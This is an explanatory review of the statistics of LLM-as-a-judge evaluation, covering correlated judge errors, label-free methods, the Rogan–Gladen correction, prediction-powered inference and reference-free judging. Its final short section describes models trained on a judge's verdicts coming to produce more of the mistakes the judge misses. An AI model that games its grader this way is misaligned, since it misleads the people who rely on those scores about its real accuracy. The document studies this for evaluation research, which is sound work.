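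Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the study measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On Helm they did so 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where questions usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors relative to human ratings were also correlated.

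The study then used regression to look for what such pairs had in common. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for company and, where known, architecture and size. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, and agreement was higher still when both models were accurate.

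Nobody has established why accurate models share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points to findings that different networks develop similar internal representations. The questions may also be responsible, since those that good models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that raw agreement on errors has to be compared with how attractive each question's wrong options are. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share mistakes, because two models that both gave the true answer would be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why GPT and Claude models chose some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but its sample of 46 questions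 is too small to tell.

Shared errors weaken voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in recent judges. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges, the three were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight judges were 66% accurate with a correlation of 0.20. For n judges with mean error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent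 judges is

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

which is about 1.4 for the three frontier judges. (This measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate a majority vote would be.)

Error correlation can also go into the agreement formula. For two judges with the same accuracy a,

2 · agreement − 1 = (2a−1)² + 4ρ · a(1−a)

The table shows what someone who assumed independence would conclude by applying this formula to the averages from Hossain and colleagues. PKU-SafeRLHF is a set of response pairs labelled for safety.

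| Judges and test set | True accuracy | Error correlation | Agreement | Accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 64% | 77% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 94% | 97% |
| Open-weight, PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 68% | 80% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok, PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 84% | 91% |

On RewardBench, the accuracy estimate for the frontier judges is only about five points too high, but their estimated error rate is still less than half the true rate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their agreement would give an accuracy estimate of 91%, when they are right 71% of the time.

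Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and the correlation barely changed, but they tested this on open-weight judges, which make many errors of their own. A few wrong labels would matter more for judges with an error rate of 8%. Adjusting for item difficulty, as measured by the open-weight judges, left the correlation among frontier judges on RewardBench almost unchanged, which suggests that the correlation isn't simply due to all judges struggling with the same items. Errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so a mixed panel comes closer to independence, but measuring that correlation required labels.

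### Modelling the correlation

Defenders of label-free estimation can reply that independence is assumed for convenience, and that a better model would include the correlation. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this for panels of different judges, using a model from physics to represent how their votes depend on one another. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, do the same for repeated verdicts from one judge.

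They had seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether 250 responses to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged every response ten times under each of three prompts. On the 150 responses in the easier set, correlations between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 when correct and wrong responses were considered separately. By the formula above, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

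The standard latent class model counts how many of the ten verdicts were passes and assumes the verdicts are independent, with one probability of passing for correct outputs and another for wrong ones. Strongly correlated verdicts mostly produce counts of 0 or 10. Independent verdicts would produce such counts only if the judge almost never erred, so the model estimates that the judge is nearly perfect. It overestimated Youden's J in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, by a median of 0.31.

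Zhang and Martinez's beta-binomial model gives each output its own probability of passing. It draws these probabilities from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with one mean for correct outputs and another for wrong ones. An extra parameter, the correlation ρ, sets how far the probabilities spread around those means. If ρ is unknown, four verdicts per output are not always enough to determine the parameters, but five almost always are.

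To test both models against a known truth, Zhang and Martinez simulated 250 outputs from a judge with a J of 0.75. The table shows how often a 95% interval for the judge's total error rate (1 − J) contained the true value when each output had five verdicts.

| Correlation between verdicts | Model assuming independence | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 93% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 71% |
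| 0.75 | 0% | 58% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 37% |

On simulated data that follows its assumptions exactly, the new model nearly solves the problem at a correlation of 0.25, but its intervals are also too confident at 0.50 and above. Every correlation measured on the easier set was in that higher range. On the real verdicts for that set, a Bayesian version did better, and 90% of its intervals for θ contained the true value. Its intervals for the rate at which judges passed wrong responses did equally well, but they were 0.53 wide on average, about half of the possible range.

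Repeated runs of one judge cannot reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. If it passes a faulty proof in all ten runs, those verdicts are identical to the ones a sound proof would get. When the correlation is 1, every output effectively has one verdict, and the data determine the pass rate p but not θ. At lower correlations, the beta-binomial model infers how common such mistakes are from the assumed shape of the distribution, not from direct evidence of them. A different judge might expose the faulty proof, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

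With no labels, the model also requires the assumption that J is positive, which means the judge passes correct outputs more often than wrong ones. In a simulation with a J of −0.30 and a true accuracy of 30%, the label-free estimate was 30 points too high. The assumption can also fail with real judges. Only one of the three prompts withheld the right answer and so produced a reference-free score. With that prompt, all seven judges had a J of zero or less on the harder questions, and the model's estimates ranked correct responses below wrong ones more often than not (mean AUROC 0.37). The judges were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off where possible, and the estimates of J are rough because only about 24 of the 100 responses to the harder questions were correct.

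When J was above 0.8, the label-free estimate of θ was off by less than 3 points on average, but when J was below 0.2 it was off by 34. The method therefore works well with a good judge, but the verdicts alone don't reliably show whether the judge is good. Zhang and Martinez recommend estimating J from a small labelled sample first, so they accept much of the opposing view that some labels are needed.

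### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

Another label-free method assumes that one model's scores are trustworthy, rather than that errors are independent. Training a language model to follow instructions often makes it more accurate but overconfident, while the base model is better calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to correct the instruction-trained model's confidence.

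The method looks for contradictions between the two models' scores. Suppose the strong model gives half of all cases a 10% chance of being true and the other half a 70% chance, which implies that 40% are true. The weak model gives every case 50% and is known to be calibrated, so 50% must be true. The method then finds the smallest change to the strong model's scores that removes the contradiction. With the Brier score as the measure, the scores become 20% and 80%. This lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true frequencies in the two halves are, as long as they average 50%.

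Such a guaranteed improvement is possible only when the two models are not "mutually calibrated", that is, when no possible pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated at once. If the strong model had assigned 30% and 70% to the two halves, the averages would match and the method would change nothing, even if the first half came true 70% of the time and the second 30%. In the original example, the correction fixes the average but can't show whether 20% and 80% are right for their halves.

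The guarantee also requires the weak model to be calibrated, although a version of it still holds if the weak model's calibration error is small enough. If the true average in the example were 40%, as the strong model predicted, the same correction would raise the Brier score by 0.01.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, the method cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.127 to 0.035 and that of Ministral-3-8B from 0.166 to 0.022. The ECE of Llama-3.1-8B fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.253 to 0.134, while a standard correction fitted on labelled data reduced it to 0.036. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the Llama base model, which gave unusually many low-confidence answers and was therefore a less useful reference. They advise using the method only when prior knowledge or a small labelled check supports the choice of weak model. They also warn that the method may require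 too much computation to be feasible for open-ended answers.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

All these methods add an assumption to the unlabelled data, and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that some assumption is unavoidable. They consider the case where there is plenty of labelled data from one setting but only unlabelled data from another. For an arbitrary classifier, the available data and the assumptions about what changed determine accuracy in the new setting only if they also determine the probability of each label for every input. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

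The same data can support two different accuracy estimates. Suppose half of a model's old outputs answered easy questions and half answered hard ones, and people found that 90% of the easy answers and 50% of the hard ones were correct, or 70% overall. In a new batch, only 40% of the questions are easy. If the model is as reliable as before on each type of question, an assumption called covariate shift, its accuracy on the new batch is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%.

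Under the alternative, label shift, the share of correct answers changed, but the mix of easy and hard questions stayed the same among correct answers and among wrong answers. In the old data, 64% of correct answers and 17% of wrong answers were to easy questions. Since 40% of the new questions are easy, accuracy under label shift must be 49%. The unlabelled batch gives no reason to prefer 66% to 49%.

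Garg and colleagues show that accuracy can still be estimated without new labels under either covariate shift or label shift, if one knows which applies. Their method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of outputs above it on the old labelled data equals the accuracy measured there. It then uses the share of new outputs above that threshold as its accuracy estimate. On image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method still uses labels from the old setting, and it must fail on some kinds of change.

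Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a similar result for panels of language models whose errors may depend on one another in any way. For any pattern of votes, the true share of positive items could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the panel might vote the same way on positive and negative items. Assuming that positive items get at least as many positive votes as negative items do doesn't help, because the votes could still be unrelated to the truth.

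Outside knowledge of the error rates narrows the range. If a judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. A judge with a pass rate of 73%, a sensitivity of at least 0.95 and a specificity of at least 0.60 would put θ between 55% and 77%. These bounds hold however the errors are correlated, but someone has to establish the two minimum rates first, and the votes can't supply them.

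## The view that accuracy needs a labelled sample

A labelled sample can supply the judge's error rates. People label a few hundred outputs, compare their labels with the judge's verdicts, and count how often the judge accepts a wrong output and how often it rejects a correct one. They can then use those error rates to correct the judge's verdicts on thousands of unchecked outputs.

The main argument for labelling a sample is the size of the judge's errors. In one of Fiedler's tests, Mistral Large judged answers to law questions from MMLU-Pro. It passed 72% of the answers from Gemma 3 12B and 70% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, but the models' true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The judge ranked the two models correctly and got the gap between them almost exactly right, but only because its errors happened to cancel. Its estimate of each model's accuracy was 39 points too high. With labels for a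 third of the questions, a correction called PPI++ (explained below) brought the estimate for Gemma 3 down to 37%.

### Working backwards from the pass rate

The simplest correction solves the pass-rate equation for θ. In the form p = (1−q0) + (q1+q0−1)·θ, subtracting 1−q0 from both sides and dividing by Youden's J gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Model B from the running example has a pass rate of 67.5%, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. This judge would pass 40% of the outputs of a model that got everything wrong and 95% of the outputs of a model that got everything right. B's pass rate is 27.5 points above the bottom of that 55-point range, so its accuracy is 27.5/55 = 50%. The same calculation for model A gives 60%, which is its true accuracy.

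Lee and colleagues credit the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula requires a judge with a J above zero, and sampling error can push the result below 0% or above 100%. If the same judge passed 35% of a small batch, the formula would give an accuracy of −9%, which one would report as zero.

### How precise the correction is

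The error rates are only estimates, so the corrected accuracy has two sources of uncertainty. If the judge scores n outputs, and the labelled sample contains m1 correct outputs and m0 wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)²·q0(1−q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1−q1)/m1] / J²

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks the first term, but only more labels can shrink the other two. Dividing by J² makes all three terms larger. With 200 labelled outputs, 100 correct and 100 wrong, and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 95% interval for model B is 50% plus or minus 9.6 points.

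The interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes it more reliable in small samples. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, it contained the true accuracy, θ, about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained θ, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The paper also gives an example where about 200 labels produce an interval with a total width of less than 10 points. This example is unusually favourable because its pass rate of 30% and specificity of 0.70 imply an accuracy of exactly zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

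Labels for correct and wrong outputs aren't equally valuable. For model B, uncertainty about specificity contributes five times as much variance as uncertainty about sensitivity, so it makes sense to label more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten outputs of each kind, estimating the judge's error rates from them, and choosing the rest so that

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √((1−q0)/(1−q1))

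Applying the rule to B gives 115 wrong answers and 85 correct ones, and narrows the margin from 9.6 to 9.2 points. The rule assumes a judge that makes few errors of either kind, and B is a weaker judge. Minimising the variance directly for B gives 138 wrong answers and 62 correct ones, and a margin of 8.9 points. Both gains are modest, and they can be hard to obtain because the labels are needed to find out which answers are wrong.

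The 200 labels could also measure B's accuracy without the judge. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of B's outputs, the share that is correct estimates θ to within 6.9 points. In this example, using the labels to correct the judge gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge, even with unlimited verdicts.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labelling alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, J has to be above about 0.71, and even then the correction helps only for models of middling accuracy. When both rates are 0.90, it helps for accuracies between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous responses is better, and human labelling alone gave the lower variance in every case. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark they describe as easier,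 GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

### Adjusting the labelled mean

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to measure the judge. If those labels come from a random sample of the model's own outputs, it throws away the most direct evidence about accuracy, which is the share of them that is correct. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps it. PPI starts with the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs and adds the judge's average error, as measured on the labelled ones:

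estimate = p(unlabelled) + [accuracy(labelled) − p(labelled)]

Moving the terms around gives a more intuitive version:

estimate = accuracy(labelled) + [p(unlabelled) − p(labelled)]

Suppose 108 of 200 labelled outputs from model B are correct, or 54%. The judge passes 70% of these 200 outputs, but only 67.5% of the thousands without labels. This suggests that the labelled sample happens to have slightly too many correct answers. PPI subtracts the 2.5-point difference from 54% and gives 51.5%, which is closer to the true 50%.

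Even a very inaccurate judge doesn't bias this estimate, though it does add noise. People chose the labelled outputs at random, so the judge's expected pass rate is the same on both sets, and the expected difference between the two rates is zero. This is true even if the judge passes wrong answers and rejects correct ones.

PPI++ limits the noise by giving the difference a weight λ:

estimate = accuracy(labelled) + λ · [p(unlabelled) − p(labelled)]

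A weight of 1 gives PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because it only multiplies something that averages zero. With n labelled outputs and N unlabelled ones, the variance is

[Var(Y) − 2λ·Cov(Y, score) + λ²·Var(score)]/n + λ²·Var(score)/N

where Y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, λ = Cov(Y, score) / [(1 + n/N)·Var(score)]. For a pass-or-fail judge with plenty of unlabelled outputs, this is θ(1−θ)·J / [p(1−p)], or 0.63 for model B. As J falls to zero, so does λ, and PPI++ turns into the plain labelled mean. The Rogan–Gladen estimate has no such fallback, because it divides by J.

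The table compares the methods for model B. They all use the same random sample of 200 labelled outputs, half of which are correct. The number of judge verdicts is unlimited.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.6 points |
| Labelled mean, no judge | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points |

Reaching the PPI++ margin without a judge would take about 305 labels. In practice one has to estimate λ from the labels, which can cause a small bias when there are few of them.

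### Calibrating the scores first

PPI also works with numerical scores, but then their scale matters. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested it on published scores from several automatic evaluators. In the first task, they estimated how often people preferred each model's responses to those of other models. With 100 labels, the mean squared error was 0.0014 for the labelled mean and 0.495 for PPI, about 350 times as large. Errors that big are impossible with scores between 0 and 1, so some of the evaluators must have used a much wider scale. The largest errors came from a few evaluators, including Skywork and Athene. PPI was still unbiased, so unbiasedness alone is a weak reason to use it.

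The remedy is to calibrate the scores on the labelled sample before using them. Linear calibration fits the line a·score + b that best predicts which labelled outputs are correct, then averages the line's predictions over all outputs. In large samples, this is equivalent to PPI++ with an unrestricted λ. The official PPI software keeps λ between 0 and 1. Removing that limit reduced the error in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset and sample size on three standard datasets that don't involve language models.

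Isotonic calibration replaces the line with any function that never decreases as the score rises. The fit uses only the order of the scores, so a score that ranks outputs well can be used to estimate accuracy even if its original values were meaningless. For example, when the evaluator ArmoRM scored answers to mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from 8% in the lowest of twelve score groups to 92% in the highest. Yet its raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.47, nearly twice that of a constant guess of 0.5. Calibrating them on 100 labels reduced the error to 0.20.

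Calibration removes the damage, but it then improves only slightly on using labels alone. The table shows how much linear calibration reduced the mean squared error of the labelled mean. In the correctness benchmark, each item was a pair of responses from one model, one correct and one wrong, and the task was to estimate how often the first was correct, which isn't quite the same as a model's accuracy.

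| Benchmark | 100 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Correctness | 9.8% | 10.5% |

A 10% reduction means that 100 labels with the evaluator are worth about 111 without it. When the sample is very small, flexible calibration can also fit its noise. In simulations with 20 labels, the 95% intervals after isotonic calibration contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time. Leaving each output out of the calibration used to correct it raised this to between 90% and 93%, but made the intervals wider.

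### Reusing a correction on another model

PPI needs labels from the model whose accuracy it estimates. Suppose a team has labelled only model A's outputs and wants to evaluate model B, whose true accuracy is 50%. A's labelled accuracy is 60%, and the judge passes 73% of A's outputs and 67.5% of B's. PPI would estimate 60 + 67.5 − 73 = 54.5% for B, which is 4.5 points too high. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50% because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both models. Lee and colleagues say the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it stays accurate when the share of correct outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't change.

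PPI++ can't avoid this by using a different weight. Fiedler shows that when two models share one set of labels, only a weight of 1/J removes the bias, and that PPI++ with this weight is exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In the example, multiplying the difference of −5.5 points by 1/0.55 gives −10 points, which lowers A's 60% to B's 50%.

A team could therefore label one model's outputs and correct every later model without new labels. But suppose the judge's specificity is really 0.50 on a new model, not the 0.60 measured earlier. If half the new model's answers are correct, its pass rate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 72.5%. The old correction gives (0.725 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 59%, although the true accuracy is 50%. The extra wrong answers that pass make up only 5% of all outputs, but division by J turns them into an error of 9 points. With a J of 0.18, the same 5% would become 28 points. Fiedler's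 general formula for the error is

(θ·ΔJ − Δq0) / J

where ΔJ and Δq0 are the new model's J and specificity minus the values used in the correction, and the J in the denominator is the one used in the correction. In this case, the corrected 59% is still much better than the raw 72.5%. It would nonetheless make the new model look almost as good as model A, which is really ten points better.

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true gap of five points. When their J values differed by 0.05, intervals based on a shared correction contained the true gap too rarely, even with a moderately good judge, and still less often as J fell. In other simulations, one model's J stayed at 0.30 while the other's rose to 0.60. At 0.60, the shared correction gave a larger error than the raw pass rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model performed much better.

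The biology questions in MMLU-Pro gave a more extreme result. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, so the true gap was 4.8 points in Gemma's favour. Two judges read the models' reasoning with the final answer removed. The labelled sample was a random third of the questions, and the shared correction used only Qwen's labels. The table shows the estimated gap in points, with 95% intervals.

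| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate, same number of labels as shared | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

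The raw pass rates rank the wrong model higher, and the shared correction makes the mistake two to three times as large. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Qwen's error rates were wrong for Gemma. When both models use the same error rates, the terms in q0 cancel and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Here −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can change the size of a gap but not which model ranks higher.

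PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the gap by about nine points. Fiedler links this to the very poor judges. Another likely cause is the single random split of the questions. With a poor judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled mean, which is unbiased but can be off by chance, and all of these PPI++ estimates used labels from the same third of the questions.

Besides comparing J across models, Fiedler recommends checking that J is high enough for each to give stable estimates, and reporting a confidence interval for the difference, ΔJ. Both checks clearly showed a problem on biology. With Mistral Large, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

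The checks looked better on mathematics, but the shared correction still failed. The two models were practically tied, with a true gap of 0.3 points, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero for both judges. Yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated gaps of less than one point. With Mistral Large, the measured difference in J was 0.12, which was too small to distinguish from chance but large enough to cause an error of about five points. Fiedler therefore treats J and ΔJ as warning signs, because a good result on both doesn't prove that a correction is safe. A team that has measured ΔJ already has labelled outputs from every model, so it can use PPI++ instead.

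### How many labels a judge can save

With separate labels for each model, the possible saving depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a pass-or-fail judge can make n labels worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. Having more unlabelled outputs doesn't raise this limit. It applies to every unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts, and PPI++ with the best weight reaches it when unlabelled outputs are plentiful. For model B, ρ² is 0.34, which gives the factor of 1.53 behind the 305 labels above.

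Their best-known result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of labels needed. More exactly, this limit applies when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's true accuracy. Agreement is the share of the model's outputs on which the judge's verdict is right. It equals the judge's own accuracy at the task only when each question has two possible answers. If a question has four options and the answer is D, a judge that picks B is wrong but can still correctly reject a model's C, so its agreement can be higher than its accuracy.

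The limit of two is a best case. If agreement and accuracy are both 90%, the factor is at most 1.8, and it reaches 1.8 only if the judge never passes a wrong answer. The judge in the running example does worse. On a model with 95% accuracy, its agreement is 93%, which meets the condition, but the factor is only 1.25. On model B, which has 50% accuracy, its agreement is 77.5%. This doesn't meet the condition, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but the factor is still only 1.53.

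A judge that usually agrees with the true labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is 90% accurate and a judge passes a random 90% of its outputs, the judge agrees with the truth on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, and its pass rate equals the model's accuracy. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness, so they save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limits for models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU, and on MT-Bench, where the judge compares chatbot responses. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised it a little. The factor then slightly exceeded two when Llama-3.1-405B evaluated Llama-3-70B, but not when it evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer judges are better, but so are the models they evaluate, and the condition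 depends on how the two compare.

A judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model raises this limit. If it makes a fraction ε as many, the limit rises to 2/ε, so with a judge that makes half as many errors, each label could in principle be as useful as four labels without the judge. Such a judge is possible when the model is weak, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Someone who already knows the judge's error rates can also avoid the limit, but takes on the risks of reusing a correction.

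In the same paper, Dorner and colleagues re-ranked the ten best models on the Helm leaderboard as of July 2024 without a correction. They used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which has 79% accuracy on MMLU, as the key, and the order changed drastically. Llama-3-70B was one of the ten, and this key gives it a perfect score because a model always agrees with its own answers.

The opposite problem arises with models that are better than the judge. Suppose 100 questions have two possible answers each, and the judge gets 79 right. Models X and Y also get those 79 right, but X gets five more right and Y gets ten more. The judge's key marks only these extra correct answers wrong, so X scores 95 and Y, the better model, scores 90. A judge with lower accuracy can do less harm if its mistakes are random. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a key with 60% accuracy and random errors, the ranking of the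 ten models barely changed.

### When to leave the judge out

A plain labelled sample is often the better choice for measuring one model's accuracy, especially if the model is good. For a model with 95% accuracy, estimating θ to within two points takes about 460 random labels without a judge, or 365 using PPI++ with the running example's judge. With the same judge, Rogan–Gladen would need about 1,800 labels from the same model. Saving 95 labels may be worthwhile if each takes an expert an hour, but probably not if each takes a minute and someone has to build and maintain the judge. Plain labels are a better choice still when the judge is poor, because PPI++ then gives nearly the same answer with more work.

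The judge is more useful when a team evaluates a weak model on a task that is easy to check, or when verdicts cost almost nothing and labels are very expensive. Rogan–Gladen is useful more narrowly, for repeated evaluations where one labelled set serves many models. Ten models with 200 labels each would need 2,000 labels, while one shared set might need only a few hundred. But sharing a set assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on all ten models, and on the biology questions that assumption failed with just two.

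## Does a judge without a reference track correctness or plausibility?

A team that hasn't measured its judge's error rates can't correct the pass rate, but it may still want to know whether the rate is too high or too low. People usually suspect that it is too high, because they think a judge without a reference answer scores how convincing an output looks, and wrong answers can be very convincing. Others think a capable judge can work out the right answer itself.

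### When a pass rate is too high

Subtracting θ from both sides of the pass-rate equation gives the size of the error:

p − θ = (1−θ)(1−q0) − θ(1−q1)

The first term is the share of outputs that are wrong and pass, and the second is the share that are correct and fail. The pass rate is too high when the first term is larger, which happens when

θ < (1−q0) / [(1−q0) + (1−q1)]

The judge in the running example passes 40% of wrong answers and fails 5% of correct ones, so the limit is 0.40/0.45, or 89%. Its pass rate overstates accuracy for models below 89% and understates it for models above, so a model with 95% accuracy gets a pass rate of 92%.

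A lenient judge is therefore too optimistic about most models, but a strict judge can be too pessimistic. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human ratings. The human raters accepted 72% of the answers and the judge only 62%. For example, the judge could fail an answer that was correct but not specific enough. With these error rates, its pass rate would be too low for any model with an accuracy above about 18%, which includes nearly any model worth testing.

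The wording of the prompt can determine whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge programs of which about 30% were correct. With a strict prompt, it passed 10% of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. With a more balanced prompt, it passed 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. These figures imply that it passed 3% of all the programs with the strict prompt and about 94% with the balanced one. Youden's J, the difference between the pass rates for correct and wrong programs, was no higher than 0.10 with either prompt, so we can learn little about the programs' correctness from either overall pass rate.

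### Questions the judge can't answer

Judges without a reference tend to be lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) compared verdicts with and without a reference in three languages. Without one, the judges tended to accept too many wrong answers. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. We can infer little about the typical effect from that maximum, but the changes generally agreed with human annotations on a subset of the answers. Judges may also be more lenient in languages with less training data, according to earlier work cited in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026).

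Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge's verdicts depend on whether it can answer the question itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators graded each answer. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human grades (Cohen's κ) when it marked single answers as correct or incorrect.

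| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions a judge had answered wrongly, its verdicts without a reference were not much better than chance. The same judges did far better on these questions with a human-written reference, so the questions could be graded. But agreement was also modest on many questions the judges had answered correctly, so being able to answer a question doesn't guarantee a good verdict on it.

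A low κ doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so Krumdick and colleagues also counted the two kinds of error separately. On average, judges passed their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference.

Sometimes the answer is in a document that the judge hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that told a user its three passages about house extensions didn't give the cost of adding a second floor, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the assistant's answer found nothing wrong in three runs, but it flagged the error once it could read the passages. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of statements to check against source documents, three judges had a J of 0.13 to 0.17 without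 the source and 0.55 to 0.59 with it (calculated from their balanced accuracies). The best judge without the source did worse than the worst judge with it, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold.

### Training against the judge

Training a model on a judge's verdicts rewards every output that the judge passes, including wrong ones. The model then produces more of the mistakes that the judge misses, so the judge's specificity falls. This doesn't happen when a team uses the judge only to measure the model, because the judge's mistakes then don't change what the model writes.

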